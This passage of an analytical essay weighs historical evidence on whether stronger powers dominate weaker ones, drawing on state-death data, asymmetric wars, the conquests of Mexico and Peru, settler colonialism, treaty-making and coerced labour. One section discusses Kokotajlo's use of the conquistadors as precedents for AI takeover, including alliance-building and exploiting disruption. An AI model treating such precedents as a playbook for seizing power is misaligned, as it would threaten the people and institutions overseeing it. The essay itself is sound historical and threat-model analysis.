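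Location had a clearer effect. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than other states. Fazal explains this as a commitment problem. Each rival fears that the other will seize the buffer and grow stronger, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. So although a nearby rival can sometimes protect a weak people, it can also give a strong neighbour another reason to invade first.

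The weak link between power and survival may partly reflect which states were counted. The standard register, from the Correlates of War project, includes a state before 1920 only if both Britain and France had formal diplomatic missions there. Fazal, in *State Membership in the International System*, calls this extremely Eurocentric and adds states that had signed treaties of alliance, commerce or navigation with either country. But a polity too weak or remote to get such a treaty would still be missing, which makes it harder to tell whether weak states were less likely to survive.

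The standard register has 23 states in 1820, all in Europe and the Americas, while the political scientists Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths find about 219, according to *Before Colonization* in the Asian Review of Books. They use looser criteria, under which a state needs at least 10,000 people, autonomy over a specific population, and sovereignty that is either uncontested or acknowledged by the relevant outsiders. Butcher and Griffiths (2025) conclude in *Before Colonization* that there were more states in 1825 than there are today, and that European colonialism brought mass state death.

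Even a complete list of dead states would include some that did not end by conquest. *Codebook International System(s) Dataset (ISD), Version 2* (Butcher and Griffiths, 2020) separates colonisation and conquest from voluntary unification, dissolution and partition. It dates the end of four Māori states to 28 October 1835, when Māori chiefs declared New Zealand independent. On paper, those states died by joining a union meant to keep foreigners from taking over. The codebook dates the end of New Zealand itself to February 1840, when chiefs first signed the Treaty of Waitangi with Britain. A simple tally would count five state deaths, but only the last has much to do with a stronger party's power.

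### Wars between very unequal sides

In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguin-Toft measures each side's strength at the start of the war by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He halves the stronger side's figure, because great powers usually have commitments elsewhere, and includes the war if the result is still at least five times the weaker side's figure. He counts only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths a year, and leaves out the few in which the gap narrowed dramatically during the fighting.

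The stronger side won 71.5 percent of 200 such wars between 1800 and 2003, but its advantage shrank over time.

| Period | Wars | Stronger side won | Weaker side won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 34 | 88.2% | 11.8% |
| 1850–99 | 78 | 79.5% | 20.5% |
| 1900–49 | 43 | 65.1% | 34.9% |
| 1950–99 | 43 | 48.8% | 51.2% |

Arreguin-Toft argues that the outcome depends more on how the two sides' strategies match than on their starting power. The stronger side tends to win when both fight in the same way, for instance with regular armies in open battle, but the weaker side tends to win when they fight in opposite ways, as when a regular army faces guerrillas who avoid battle.

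Arreguin-Toft thinks the rival explanations cover only part of the pattern. Andrew Mack argued in 1975 that the weak win because they have more at stake. That could explain why the strong sometimes lose, but not why they lose more often than they used to. The spread of modern weapons fits that trend, but it explains the defeats themselves less well. A third explanation is that authoritarian states fight weaker opponents better than democracies do, and fewer strong states are now authoritarian. Arreguin-Toft replies that this difference may not last through a war, since democracies often restrict civil liberties once they are fighting.

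If strategy explains these outcomes, the protection it gives the weaker side probably depends on what the stronger side wants. Guerrillas can make a country very expensive to govern. They are more vulnerable to an enemy that wants the land empty, because removing the population removes the people who feed and hide them.

The ratios also exaggerate how unequal the sides in these wars were. Because Arreguin-Toft multiplies people by soldiers, a country with a little over three times as many of each as its opponent scores ten to one. He treats technology as a multiplier of power and leaves it out of the measure. His formula makes China far stronger than Britain at the start of the First Opium War in 1839, although British warships could destroy China's coastal defences almost at will.

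Which side won can depend on when the outcome is judged. The two most recent of the 200 wars are the American-led invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq. The percentages add up only if both count as victories for the stronger side, but the Taliban retook Kabul in 2021. Ethiopia, the weaker side, defeated Italy but later lost to it. A count of wars would record a win and a loss for Ethiopia, whereas Ertan and colleagues record one colonised country.

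### Whether the Europeans were stronger

In the usual picture of colonial expansion, a stronger Europe overran a weaker world from 1492 onwards. Much of this picture rests on the "military revolution" thesis, which Kinkel (2019) summarises in a review. According to this thesis, between 1450 and 1750 guns and new kinds of fortresses forced European rulers to field larger, better-trained armies, which required bigger bureaucracies. The armies and bureaucracies are then supposed to have given Europe its empires.

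*Empires of the Weak* (Sharman 2019) denies that Europeans had any general military superiority in this period. Their large armies stayed at home, and the expeditions they sent overseas were tiny. In the Americas, disease did much of the damage. In Asia and Africa, Europeans who wanted a trading post generally had to get permission from a local ruler who could have thrown them out. Sharman's article *Myths of military revolution* argues that before the Industrial Revolution Europeans expanded by finding local allies and, above all, by deferring to powerful non-Western states. Deference did not always save them, and the Sultan of Oman drove the Portuguese out of Oman in 1650.

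The dates that Ertan and colleagues assign fit this account well. Before 1750, Western Europeans had colonised all 25 of the sample's countries in the Americas but only four of the 86 elsewhere. Those four were the Philippines, Sri Lanka and the previously uninhabited islands of Cape Verde and Mauritius. The one-fifth rule leaves out some conquests, such as the Dutch seizure of Jakarta in 1619, but these were mostly of ports and the land around them.

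So the long period of trade between Europeans and Asian empires is poor evidence that a stronger Europe held back. If anything, it shows the Mughals and other rulers tolerating foreigners who were much weaker on land. This adds some cases of coexistence in which the Europeans were the weaker party, but it also removes a large group of apparent exceptions to the rule that the strong dominate. Europe did conquer most of Africa and much of Asia once it had steamships, quinine and better guns, so Sharman's shorter period of European supremacy makes supremacy and conquest look more closely connected.

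Sharman may push his argument too far. European ships were often superior at sea long before European soldiers could march far inland. By the 1790s the British East India Company had more revenue than any Indian state, and British control of the sea helped it defeat the kingdom of Mysore. A review of *Empires of the Weak* quoted on Book Marks, a site that collects reviews, contrasts Sharman with Philip Hoffman, who argues that an unusual form of military competition drove European innovation. A reader can accept much of Hoffman's view and still doubt that a few hundred Portuguese were a match for the Mughal army.

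The dispute matters for counting because people easily infer strength from victory. A historian who knows that Europeans eventually ruled India can look back to 1600 and find early signs of superiority in their ships, guns or account books. Had the Mughals expelled them, the same historian could have credited Mughal cavalry and tax revenue. If "stronger" just means "the side that won", the stronger side prevails in 100 percent of cases by definition, so the figure is uninformative.

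### From the counts to "usually"

Twenty-eight of the 92 colonised countries are African countries with dates between 1881 and 1899. A few European governments took them in competition with one another, using similar weapons and sometimes the same treaties, so these are hardly 28 separate trials. Statisticians can estimate how much information such a group contains. If each pair of outcomes among $n$ cases has a correlation of $\rho$, the group is worth about

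$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent cases. Nobody knows the right correlation for the partition of Africa, but if it were 0.5, the 28 countries would be worth about two.

Modern borders create the opposite problem by merging encounters that were separate. Ertan and colleagues count Nigeria as one case, colonised in 1885. Butcher and Griffiths list at least ten states in the same area, with end dates from 1832 to 1902, and not all of them fell to Europeans. Ibadan, for example, destroyed its neighbour Ijaye in 1862. Ertan and colleagues also give Indonesia a single colonisation date, 1755, but Butcher and Griffiths list the Balinese kingdom of Badung as lasting until 1906. Many of these states also had vague borders and overlapping rulers, which makes it hard to say when one stopped being independent.

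Uneven records also bias the count. Historians have written a great deal about the conquest of Mexico, while a large kingdom that traded peacefully with a small neighbour for two centuries may have left little besides customs records. Missing cases like that make domination look more common than it was. But small peoples whom settlers or raiders wiped out often left no records either, and Butcher and Griffiths's minimum of 10,000 people would exclude many of them, which makes domination look less common. It isn't obvious which omission is larger.

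The counts do support the claim that, between 1842 and 1937, societies without industry usually lost their independence when industrial empires competed for territory. At the start of 1842, Western Europe had not colonised 73 of the countries in Ertan and colleagues' sample. By 1937 it had colonised 54 of them, or 74 percent, and several of the rest were under Russian or Japanese rule. This is good evidence about those empires, though it comes from a small number of conquerors who copied and feared one another. It doesn't show how they treated the people they ruled, or whether those people could contest the terms.

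Counts of wars are almost no guide to how often the stronger of two unequal parties ends up ruling the other, because they leave out the pairs that never fought. Imagine 100 very unequal pairs, of which 20 go to war and the stronger side wins 14, roughly the share that Arreguin-Toft found. If 70 of the other weak parties submit without a fight and 10 live undisturbed, the stronger side ends up ruling in 84 cases. If 10 submit and 70 live undisturbed, it rules in only 24, with the same record of wars.

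## Displacement: conquest and the taking of land

A conqueror's aims matter as much to the people he defeats as how easily he wins. The Spaniards who overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires came for gold and stayed to live off other people's work. The settlers who later moved into Georgia, New South Wales and the North Island of New Zealand wanted land, and most would have preferred it uninhabited.

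### Mexico and Peru

Hernán Cortés landed on the Gulf coast of Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million subjects, and more than 200,000 people lived in its island capital, Tenochtitlán. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) retells this conquest and the next one to explain how such small forces won.

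Cortés fought Tlaxcala, an independent state and an old enemy of the Aztecs, on his way inland, and then allied with it. The Aztec ruler, Moctezuma II, let him into Tenochtitlán, where Cortés took him hostage and governed through him. The expedition was illegal, and in 1520 the governor of Cuba sent a force twice its size to arrest Cortés. He marched to the coast, defeated the force in a surprise attack and recruited the survivors. While he was away, his deputy massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city revolted. The Spaniards fought their way out at night with heavy losses. Moctezuma died around then, killed by the Spaniards in some accounts and by his own people in others.

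The survivors took shelter in Tlaxcala. Smallpox arrived the same year. *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) cites estimates that the epidemic killed 30 to 50 percent of Mexico's Indigenous people, and its victims included Moctezuma's successor. Meanwhile Cortés looked for allies. Some city-states joined him, some stayed loyal to the Aztecs, and others changed sides. When the final assault began in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 Indigenous warriors, which made the Spaniards about one percent of the army that took the city.

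Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 men. Smallpox had probably arrived before him. Koch and colleagues cite reports that epidemics killed between 30 and 50 percent of the population in the late 1520s. The emperor was probably among the dead, and two of his sons fought a civil war over the succession. Atahualpa had just won it when Pizarro invited him to a meeting, ambushed his retinue and took him hostage. The Spaniards collected a huge ransom, then killed him. They took the capital, Cuzco, with help from Incas who had lost the civil war and from peoples whom the Incas had conquered, and they ruled through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca. Manco escaped and rebelled. He wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but couldn't retake Cuzco. The Spaniards then fought each other, and the last Inca stronghold did not fall until 1572.

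### Whether small advantages were enough

Kokotajlo, who studies AI rather than history, argued that a party can take over without having more power than all its opponents combined. He thinks a small force with somewhat better technology and diplomacy can occasionally conquer a huge territory quickly, even with a tiny share of the resources, little knowledge of the country and quarrels in its own ranks. His third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in the years after 1506. Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons.

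In the talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo adds that Spanish guns took two minutes to reload, and that many Spaniards gave up their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour. The Spaniards came close to annihilation several times. He also doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. He guesses, while noting that he is not an expert, that the Spaniards also had the advantage of experience. They had conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could copy Cortés, while neither the Aztec nor the Inca emperor had met strangers who would kidnap a ruler surrounded by his own people.

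Several readers, including Matthew Barnett, objected that disease accounted for much of the conquerors' success. Kokotajlo can answer that no plague helped Albuquerque. He also estimates that the empires were four orders of magnitude larger than the forces that beat them, so losing nine tenths of their population would still have left them a thousand times larger. But losing its ruler and half its officers in one year weakens a state more than the number of deaths suggests, and in Peru the epidemic seems to have caused the civil war. For a time Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to periods of "chaos & disruption", but he dropped the limit after reading three long histories.

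Kokotajlo should probably have kept it. Both of his American cases involved an epidemic, and the Portuguese case is weaker than he suggests. He says Albuquerque had completed his plan by 1513, but Albuquerque failed to take Aden, which guards the Red Sea, that year. Portugal never closed the Red Sea route for long. Holding a chain of ports is also a much smaller achievement than ruling the empires behind them, as Sharman would point out.

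The other objection, made by the historian Matthew Restall and others, is that Indigenous allies did most of the fighting for their own reasons, so the fall of Tenochtitlán was partly a war among Mexicans. Kokotajlo accepts that about 98 percent of Cortés's army was Indigenous and makes this part of his theory. In his view, conquest is largely a matter of persuading people to obey you, and a newcomer can start small because each victory brings new allies for the next battle.

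This describes well how the Aztec state fell, but it doesn't explain why the Spaniards, rather than the Tlaxcalans, ended up ruling. Cunning may have helped. The Spaniards also benefited because ships kept bringing more of them while epidemics kept killing Indigenous people. And they were attacking empires, which had a capital to seize, a tribute system to take over and many resentful subjects. When a listener asked Kokotajlo about failed expeditions, he mentioned perhaps a dozen that found little and starved. Others met effective resistance. The Maya of Yucatán drove off a Spanish expedition in 1517, and the last Maya kingdom held out until 1697.

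Cortés was not the stronger party in 1519, since the Aztecs could have destroyed his force and nearly did. The Spaniards had a few narrow advantages and became stronger by recruiting the Aztecs' enemies. Only later, when they no longer needed these allies, could they set the terms for them as well.

### How many people died

Neither conquest was displacement in the strict sense. The lasting reward was the encomienda, a grant that gave a Spaniard the tribute and labour of a particular Indigenous community. The holder therefore had a large stake in his subjects' survival, but they still died in enormous numbers. In the Andes, the crown later drafted men to work in the mines.

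Koch and colleagues gathered 119 published estimates of regional populations in 1492 and added them up in every possible combination, without judging which were better. The middle result was 60.5 million people, and half the combinations fell between 44.8 and 78.2 million. For 1600 they used 6 million, the median of earlier estimates, which implies a fall of 54.5 million, or 90 percent. The World Economic Forum's *European colonisation of the Americas might have caused global cooling* (2019), a popular account of the same research, puts the fall at 56 million.

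These totals are less exact than they look. Published estimates for Mexico alone run from under 3 million to over 52 million. The 54.5 million is also a fall in population rather than a count of deaths, because it takes no account of people born after 1492. Later work has tended to raise the starting figure. *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* (Collen, Johar and colleagues, 2022) puts the most widely accepted recent estimates at 75 to 100 million and the decline at 75 to 95 percent. If 6 million people were left, a higher starting figure hardly changes the percentage lost. The size of the remaining population matters more. Published figures for 1600 to 1700 run from 4.5 to 14.4 million, so the loss from 60.5 million could be anywhere from 76 to 93 percent.

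Genetic studies provide a check that does not rely on colonial records. They estimate effective population size, the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic variety at the same rate. This can be far smaller than the number of people alive. *Population Histories and Genomic Diversity of South American Natives* puts the average fall over the last 20 generations at 90 percent, with 59 percent on the Pacific coast and over 99 percent in some Mexican groups. *The Legacy of Infectious Disease Exposure on the Genomic Diversity*, which uses 33 people from southern Mexico, estimates a drop from a peak of about 94,000 to a low of 4,800 some 200 years ago, with wide margins of error. The Desert Research Institute's *New Study Traces Indigenous Population Shifts in North America Before Europeans* describes a decline there that began before European contact.

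It is much harder to say how many people died of disease and how many of violence, forced labour and hunger. Koch and colleagues treat epidemics as the main cause and do not count violent deaths separately. Collen and colleagues describe a dispute between two camps, which they consider unresolved. One camp holds that people with no previous exposure to smallpox, measles and influenza died mainly because they had no immunity. The other gives more weight to war, killing, forced movement, famine and falling birth rates, with disease as one cause among several. Very early epidemics are harder to explain because people diagnosed diseases by their symptoms and because a smallpox patient stops being infectious in less time than an early Atlantic crossing took.

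The second camp's best evidence comes from Hispaniola, the first island that Spain colonised in the Americas. A census in 1508 found 60,000 Indigenous people. The friar Bartolomé de las Casas put the original population at 4 million, which would mean a loss of 98.5 percent. Even if it had been only 300,000, the loss would be 80 percent. The first well-documented smallpox epidemic there came only in 1518. Other diseases may have arrived earlier, but by 1518 the Spaniards had spent years forcing people to dig for gold while their fields went untended. In central Mexico, by contrast, witnesses described huge epidemics, and one in the 1540s may have killed 80 percent of the people.

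The causes also multiplied each other, so any split is partly arbitrary. Suppose that eight diseases arrive one after another and each kills 30 percent of those still alive. The share left is

$$0.7^8 \approx 0.06,$$

a loss of 94 percent. But populations usually recover between epidemics. If the survivors had 20 years of one percent growth after each disease, the share left would be

$$(0.7 \times 1.01^{20})^8 \approx 0.28,$$

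a loss of 72 percent. In this invented case the diseases are equally deadly both times, and the other 22 points come from whatever stopped people from having and feeding children. Forced labour, war and relocation could do that without killing anyone directly. Nobody has a reliable figure for the real share.

Most Indigenous people in Mexico and Peru were worse off than if the Spaniards had never come, and they could rarely refuse the terms. They could petition Spanish courts and sometimes won, but the judges served the crown that had conquered them. The conquest was therefore a case of domination with loss. The welfare comparison needs care, though, because merchants would also have brought smallpox. Even without dominating anyone, a Spain that came only to trade might have left the Americas worse off for generations.

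### When the land is wanted and the people are not

The Australian historian Patrick Wolfe gave the best-known account of conquest for land in *Settler Colonialism and the Elimination of the Native* (2006). Wolfe argues that settlers come to stay and need land most, so settler societies tend to eliminate those already living on it as a people. They may kill or expel them, but they may also remove children, divide common land into private plots or absorb individuals until no separate group is left to claim the territory. Wolfe calls this kind of invasion "a structure not an event", because the pressure continues after the fighting stops.

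Wolfe's best evidence is that white Americans made different rules for classifying Black and Indigenous people and benefited from both. The children of enslaved women were slaves whoever their fathers were, which gave slaveholders more workers. Indigenous people could lose their legal status through mixed ancestry, which left fewer people with claims to land.

The removals of the 1830s fit this account closely. Gray and Jenkins (2023) describe how landowners and politicians, mostly in Georgia, pushed to move Native nations west to open tribal land to slavery and cotton. These planters needed a lot of labour, but they got it by bringing in enslaved Black people. The Cherokee went to court, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but nobody enforced the decision. In 1835 federal officials signed a removal treaty with a minority Cherokee faction.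 The Cherokee government rejected the treaty, but the army then marched most of the nation west. Thousands of people died in the removals of that decade. The Cherokee could not change the terms even after winning in court, so this too was domination with loss.

Removal was never complete. Dinwoodie (2017), in *Beyond Removal*, counts 65,000 people who left the South within ten years of the Indian Removal Act of 1830, but thousands stayed. Wolfe's critics add that settlers often did want Indigenous labour. Cattle stations in northern Australia relied on Aboriginal stockmen for generations, so some families could stay on their own country. Wolfe's theory explains why settlers put pressure on the people whose land they wanted, but it explains less about why the results differed so much between colonies.

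### Australia and New Zealand

Britain colonised both countries, and settlers in both wanted pasture. James Cook had instructions to take possession of land with the consent of its inhabitants, but he claimed the east coast of Australia in 1770 without their consent. The first convicts and soldiers landed in 1788, and Britain treated the continent as land that belonged to nobody. When the settler John Batman made a treaty with Aboriginal leaders near present-day Melbourne in 1835, the governor declared it void on the grounds that the land already belonged to the Crown. In 1992, Australia's High Court finally rejected the doctrine that the land had belonged to nobody.

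A British representative arrived in New Zealand in 1840 with instructions to obtain Māori consent, and more than 500 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi. The English text gave Britain sovereignty. The Māori text, which nearly all of them signed, gave Britain a lesser power of government and left the chiefs their authority over lands and villages. Both texts allowed Māori to sell land only to the Crown.

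*Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, an essay by a non-historian, lists the usual explanations. Māori were farmers in a fairly dense population, with recognised leaders who could negotiate. They had adopted firearms quickly and built strong forts. They were useful trading partners, and by 1840 a humanitarian movement in Britain was ashamed of what had happened in Australia. Numbers probably mattered too, since New Zealand had only about 2,000 Europeans and perhaps 80,000 Māori.

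The humanitarian explanation looks weakest. The Batman treaty was only five years earlier, when the government in London was under much the same humanitarian pressure. South Australia's founding document, from 1836, reserved Aboriginal people's right to land they occupied, but the colonists sold the land anyway. As the settlers spread north and west over the next half-century, the colonial governments still made no treaties. Britain may have made none after 1840 because reversing its first decision and recognising Aboriginal ownership would have put every settler's title in doubt, but that doesn't explain why it didn't seek Aboriginal people's agreement in 1788. Aboriginal groups fought hard, but they were small, scattered and mostly without guns, so officials didn't need their agreement.

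Māori were militarily strong. At Gate Pā in 1864, some 230 men in trenches and bunkers held a fort against about 1,700 British troops, who attacked after a heavy bombardment and fell back with more than 100 killed and wounded. But by then settlers outnumbered Māori, and Britain had sent an army. At the army's peak, some 12,000 troops fought a few thousand Māori in the Waikato, and the colonial government then confiscated more than a million acres there. A new court broke up shared ownership into titles that individuals could sell, and Māori lost more land through purchases than through the war. In 1877 a judge called the treaty a "simple nullity". By about 1910 Māori held little more than a tenth of the country.

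In 1840 Māori could refuse to sign the Treaty of Waitangi, and many chiefs had reason to expect gains from trade and from a governor who would control unruly settlers, so the arrangement was close to a partnership, or at least a negotiated deal. By 1900 it was mostly domination with loss, although Māori kept four seats in Parliament and a treaty that their descendants could revive. Aboriginal Australians faced domination with loss from the time settlers reached them. Two countries are too few to isolate one cause, but guns, forts and trade seem to have delayed domination of Māori by several decades, and the terms worsened once settlers could get what they wanted without Māori consent.

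### Why the treaties got worse

The United States made so many treaties with Native nations that this kind of change can be traced over more than a century. In *U.S. Treaty Making with American Indians*, Spirling (2012) assembled almost 600 treaties and other agreements from 1784 to 1911. Spirling used a program to score how similar the wording was in every pair of documents, then used a statistical method to find the main ways in which they differed. One dimension was enough to describe these differences. Treaties about peace and friendship lay towards one end, and treaties in which nations gave up land and resources on harsh terms lay towards the other. Spirling checked this interpretation against the treaties' wording.

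In 1871 Congress ended the president's power to make treaties with Native nations, and historians often treat that year as a turning point. Spirling finds that the change made little difference to the terms of agreements, which had already become harsher in the 1820s as the United States grew stronger. In a summary for general readers, *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, Spirling concludes that institutions matter little to the weaker side when the other has overwhelming power. That conclusion is somewhat too broad, because the 1871 reform moved authority from one part of the American government to another. It did not test whether a court or ally that could overrule that government would have made a difference.

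Treaty language is an imperfect measure of outcomes, since a generous treaty might be broken within a year. Negotiators also copied from earlier treaties. Catalano (2018), in *Digitally Analyzing the Uneven Ground*, searched nearly 400 treaties for reused paragraphs and found that 89 percent of the borrowing was between treaties no more than two years apart. Documents from the same few negotiators are not independent evidence, and a new drafting habit could look like a change in policy. But the main exception to this pattern of recent borrowing supports Spirling. In an 1846 treaty with the Comanche, who dominated the southern plains and raided settlements in Texas and Mexico, American negotiators reused passages from treaties of 1789 to 1795, when the United States had faced powerful nations in Ohio.

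Economic historians have studied why Native bargaining power fell. In the 1790s the federal government had little money and almost no army, and it feared that Native nations would side with Britain. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1792 that an Indian war would cost taxpayers a thousand times what the settlements of intruders on Native land were worth. Buying land was cheaper than seizing it. An invented example shows how much the cost of war affects the price of land. Suppose a tract is worth $50,000 to the United States and $10,000 to the nation that owns it. If war is too expensive to consider, splitting the gain from a sale evenly gives a price of $30,000. If the army can take the land for $5,000 and leave the owners with nothing, the government will pay at most $5,000, and an even split gives a price of $2,500.

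Several things pushed the price down. Federal law let only the government buy Native land, so Native nations could not invite rival bids. The population of the United States grew from under 3 million in 1780 to about 38 million in 1870, and settlers moved onto land that nobody had sold. In 1807 Congress authorised the army to remove these squatters, but by 1841 it had given them a permanent right to buy their plots before anyone else. Between 1790 and 1871, a county's land was more likely to pass to the United States once settlers had moved into a neighbouring county, even in small numbers. In the Pacific Railroad Act of 1862, Congress promised to extinguish Native titles along the railway's route as fast as possible.

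Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney, in *Raid or Trade?* (1994), emphasise who paid for the fighting. Frontier militias bore much of the cost of their own attacks, which gave settlers a reason to negotiate. A standing army shifted that cost to taxpayers elsewhere. Battles became more common once the United States had a large standing army, which suggests that the share of the cost borne by the people who wanted the land mattered, as well as the total.

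In the 1790s many Native nations could still refuse to sell their land, so their treaties were negotiated deals, though often made under threat. By the later nineteenth century most could no longer do so, even when they held a signed promise. In 1851 more than 100 Native groups in California signed treaties in which they gave up about 66 million acres and kept 8.5 million. The Senate rejected the treaties in secret, and the signatories lost the land without payment. The Lakota did better at first, fighting the army to a standstill and winning a treaty in 1868 that guaranteed them the Black Hills. Prospectors found gold there in 1874, and the United States took the hills in 1877.

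## Extraction: when the stronger side needs the weaker side's labour

The prospectors who wanted the Black Hills had no use for the Lakota, whereas the Spanish could not mine silver at Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, without Andean men to dig it. In a free labour market, workers in short supply often get good terms because employers have to outbid each other. But an employer with enough force can avoid that expense by stopping the workers from leaving.

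### Free land and unfree peasants

Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, traced serfdom and slavery to scarce labour and plentiful land. In a country with more good land than its people can farm, a family might grow 100 sacks of grain a year on its own land. To hire the family, a landowner must offer at least 100 sacks, which leaves him nothing because it will grow no more on his land than on its own. A law that gives landowners all the land doesn't help them much, because a neighbour who is short of workers will offer the family nearly 100 sacks to move. The landowner can live off the family only if it can't leave. He could then take 50 of the sacks. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work cannot all exist together, although any two of them can.

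He had Russia in mind. From the late fifteenth century Moscow fought long wars that it couldn't pay for out of taxes, so it gave its soldiers land and expected peasants to support them. After it conquered the Volga basin in the 1550s, peasants left the central districts for better soil. Magnates lured others away with privileges and protection. The soldiers pressed the government to stop peasants from moving, and it gradually did. Russian peasants, who had been free before 1550, were serfs a century later. Well into the nineteenth century, Russian writers described a landowner's standing by the number of "souls", or male peasants, he owned, and seldom mentioned his acres.

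Scarce labour gives landowners a motive to coerce workers, but somebody has to supply the force, and Domar acknowledged that his theory could not predict when a government would do so. The American North, for example, had plenty of free land but became a country of family farms.

Domar's theory also implies that serfdom ends if the population grows until wages fall to subsistence. A free worker then costs hardly more than a serf and gives less trouble, so owning people becomes pointless. He wrote that the serfs then become free "provided they stay poor".

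### East and west after the Black Death

The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in the middle of the fourteenth century. In England, serfdom faded away over the following century and a half, even though Parliament tried to hold wages at their old level and keep workers in place. Domar's theory that scarce labour produces serfdom predicts the opposite, and he conceded that it was of little use here. He guessed that the landowners could not unite, because those who had lost most of their peasants wanted workers to be free to move.

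Naked Capitalism's *Labour Scarcity and Labour Coercion* (2018) summarises the rival explanations. Michael Postan, and later Douglass North and Robert Thomas, argued that labour scarcity weakened serfdom because peasants could take over vacant farms or find work in towns. Robert Brenner rejected any explanation based on the ratio of land to labour, since population losses in eastern Europe had coincided with more forced labour, the so-called second serfdom.

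In *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011) built a model in which labour scarcity can either increase or reduce coercion. An employer spends money on what they call "guns", meaning anything from armed guards to friendly judges. A worker may refuse the job, but the employer will hurt him before he gets away, so he accepts terms he would otherwise turn down. The employer can't watch everything the worker does, so he gets good work by paying a bonus when the work succeeds. The threat of harm lets him pay a smaller bonus.

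Suppose an employer pays a bonus when a worker succeeds, and a threat that costs the employer 3 cuts that bonus by 5. If the worker succeeds eight times in ten, the threat saves an average of 4, so it is worth making. If he succeeds only half the time, it saves 2.5, which is less than it costs. Effort makes success more likely, so employers use more force on the people from whom they want more effort, and a coerced worker is worse off under a more productive employer. In a free market, workers are often better off under a more productive employer.

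A shortage of labour makes force more profitable by raising the price of what a worker produces, but it also makes force less profitable by raising what he could earn elsewhere. The outcome depends on which rises more, as these invented numbers illustrate.

| | Value of a worker's output | What he could get by leaving | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the population falls | 20 | 10 | 10 |
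| Afterwards, with towns nearby | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Afterwards, with few towns and high grain prices | 28 | 13 | 15 |

Employers use less force in the second row and more in the third. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that western Europe resembled the second row. Eastern Europe had fewer and weaker towns, and western buyers wanted its grain.

This reading of the history is plausible, but they did not test it, since they did not measure the alternatives that peasants had. The comparison is also untidy because Eastern serfdom hardened mainly between the fifteenth and seventeenth centuries, and war and migration emptied Russia's central districts long after the plague. Brenner's objection still has some force, because peasants' alternatives depended partly on politics. For example, runaways were safe in a town only if its authorities refused to send them back. But on any of these accounts, scarcity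 made peasants more valuable to their lords, and peasants benefited only where they could leave.

### The mining draft in Peru

By the 1570s, epidemics had killed so many people in the Andes that free miners had become expensive. The viceroy, Francisco de Toledo, responded with the mita, a labour draft that lasted from 1573 to 1812. More than 200 Indigenous communities had to send a seventh of their adult men at a time to the silver mines at Potosí or the mercury mines at Huancavelica. Officials worked out how many men the mines needed. Like Olson's settled bandit, they also worried about wiping out the population they depended on, as earlier Spanish mining had done in the Caribbean.

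*The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell, 2010) compares districts on either side of the labour draft's old boundary. Officials chose communities by altitude and distance from the mines, so much of the boundary follows a steep drop, with quite different land on each side. Dell used only a stretch in southern Peru where the altitude is the same on both sides. Tax records from 1572 show that Spanish officials also thought the two sides were about equally prosperous just before the draft began.

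Household consumption in 2001 was about 25 percent lower inside the old boundary. Stunting among children aged six to nine was about 6 percentage points more common, in a region where 40 percent of children were stunted. The stunting result is more secure, because the height data cover up to 289 districts and almost 160,000 children, while the consumption survey covered at most 71 districts. When Dell controlled for location in the most flexible way, the estimated consumption gap was about as large but no longer statistically significant. Agüero and Campanario (2023), in *The Influence of Colonial Institutions during Economic Booms and Distributional Policies*, found that the consumption gap stayed around 30 percent through 2019, but found no significant income gap among households whose head was born in the 1990s.

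Dell's 25 percent measures the difference between two kinds of domination, because the people outside the boundary were not free either. Many lived on haciendas, large estates with a resident labour force. The crown discouraged haciendas inside the boundary because their owners competed with the mines for workers. Dell argues that hacienda owners shielded their peasants from the state and later used their political connections to get roads built, while villages inside the boundary had insecure land rights after the draft ended. The estimate doesn't show how either group would have fared if the Spaniards had never come.

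The officials' concern for the population did not save many of the people they drafted. Because the colonial censuses were fraudulent, Carpio and Guerrero (2021), in *Did the Colonial mita Cause a Population Collapse?*, counted surnames instead. Andean people first received surnames at mass baptisms after the conquest, and children took their father's. A surname therefore disappears from a district when all the men who carry it leave or die without children. On the 2011 electoral roll, districts just inside the boundary had about 37 percent fewer surnames than districts just outside.

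Carpio and Guerrero can't separate death from flight, and the two have very different implications for whether the stronger side's need for labour protects the lives of the weaker side. Agüero and Campanario also cite a dissenting study by Leticia Arroyo Abad and Noel Maurer, who compared settlements created by Toledo and found no difference in Indigenous population between those with forced labour and those without. Still, although the crown had a stake in the villages' survival, a mine operator who ruined a conscript's health lost little, because the village had to send another man in his place.

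### Rubber in the Congo

King Leopold II of Belgium held the Congo Free State as his personal colony from 1885 to 1908. In 1892, soon after the invention of the pneumatic tyre, he gave two companies, Abir and Anversoise, the sole right to collect wild rubber in large areas of the north. The work required almost no equipment, but men had to go into the forest to tap vines, and the companies could get that labour only from the local villages.

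Lowes and Montero's *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* describes how companies in the Congo forced villagers to supply rubber. Agents counted the men in each village and demanded about 4 kilograms of dried rubber from each man every two weeks. In one district, collecting it took about ten days out of fourteen. Agents earned more when their posts delivered more. Armed sentries, usually from other parts of the Congo, whipped or killed men who fell short and took their families hostage. Soldiers had to produce a human hand for every bullet to prove that they hadn't wasted ammunition. In July 1902, the companies' men were holding 44 chiefs prisoner around a single post.

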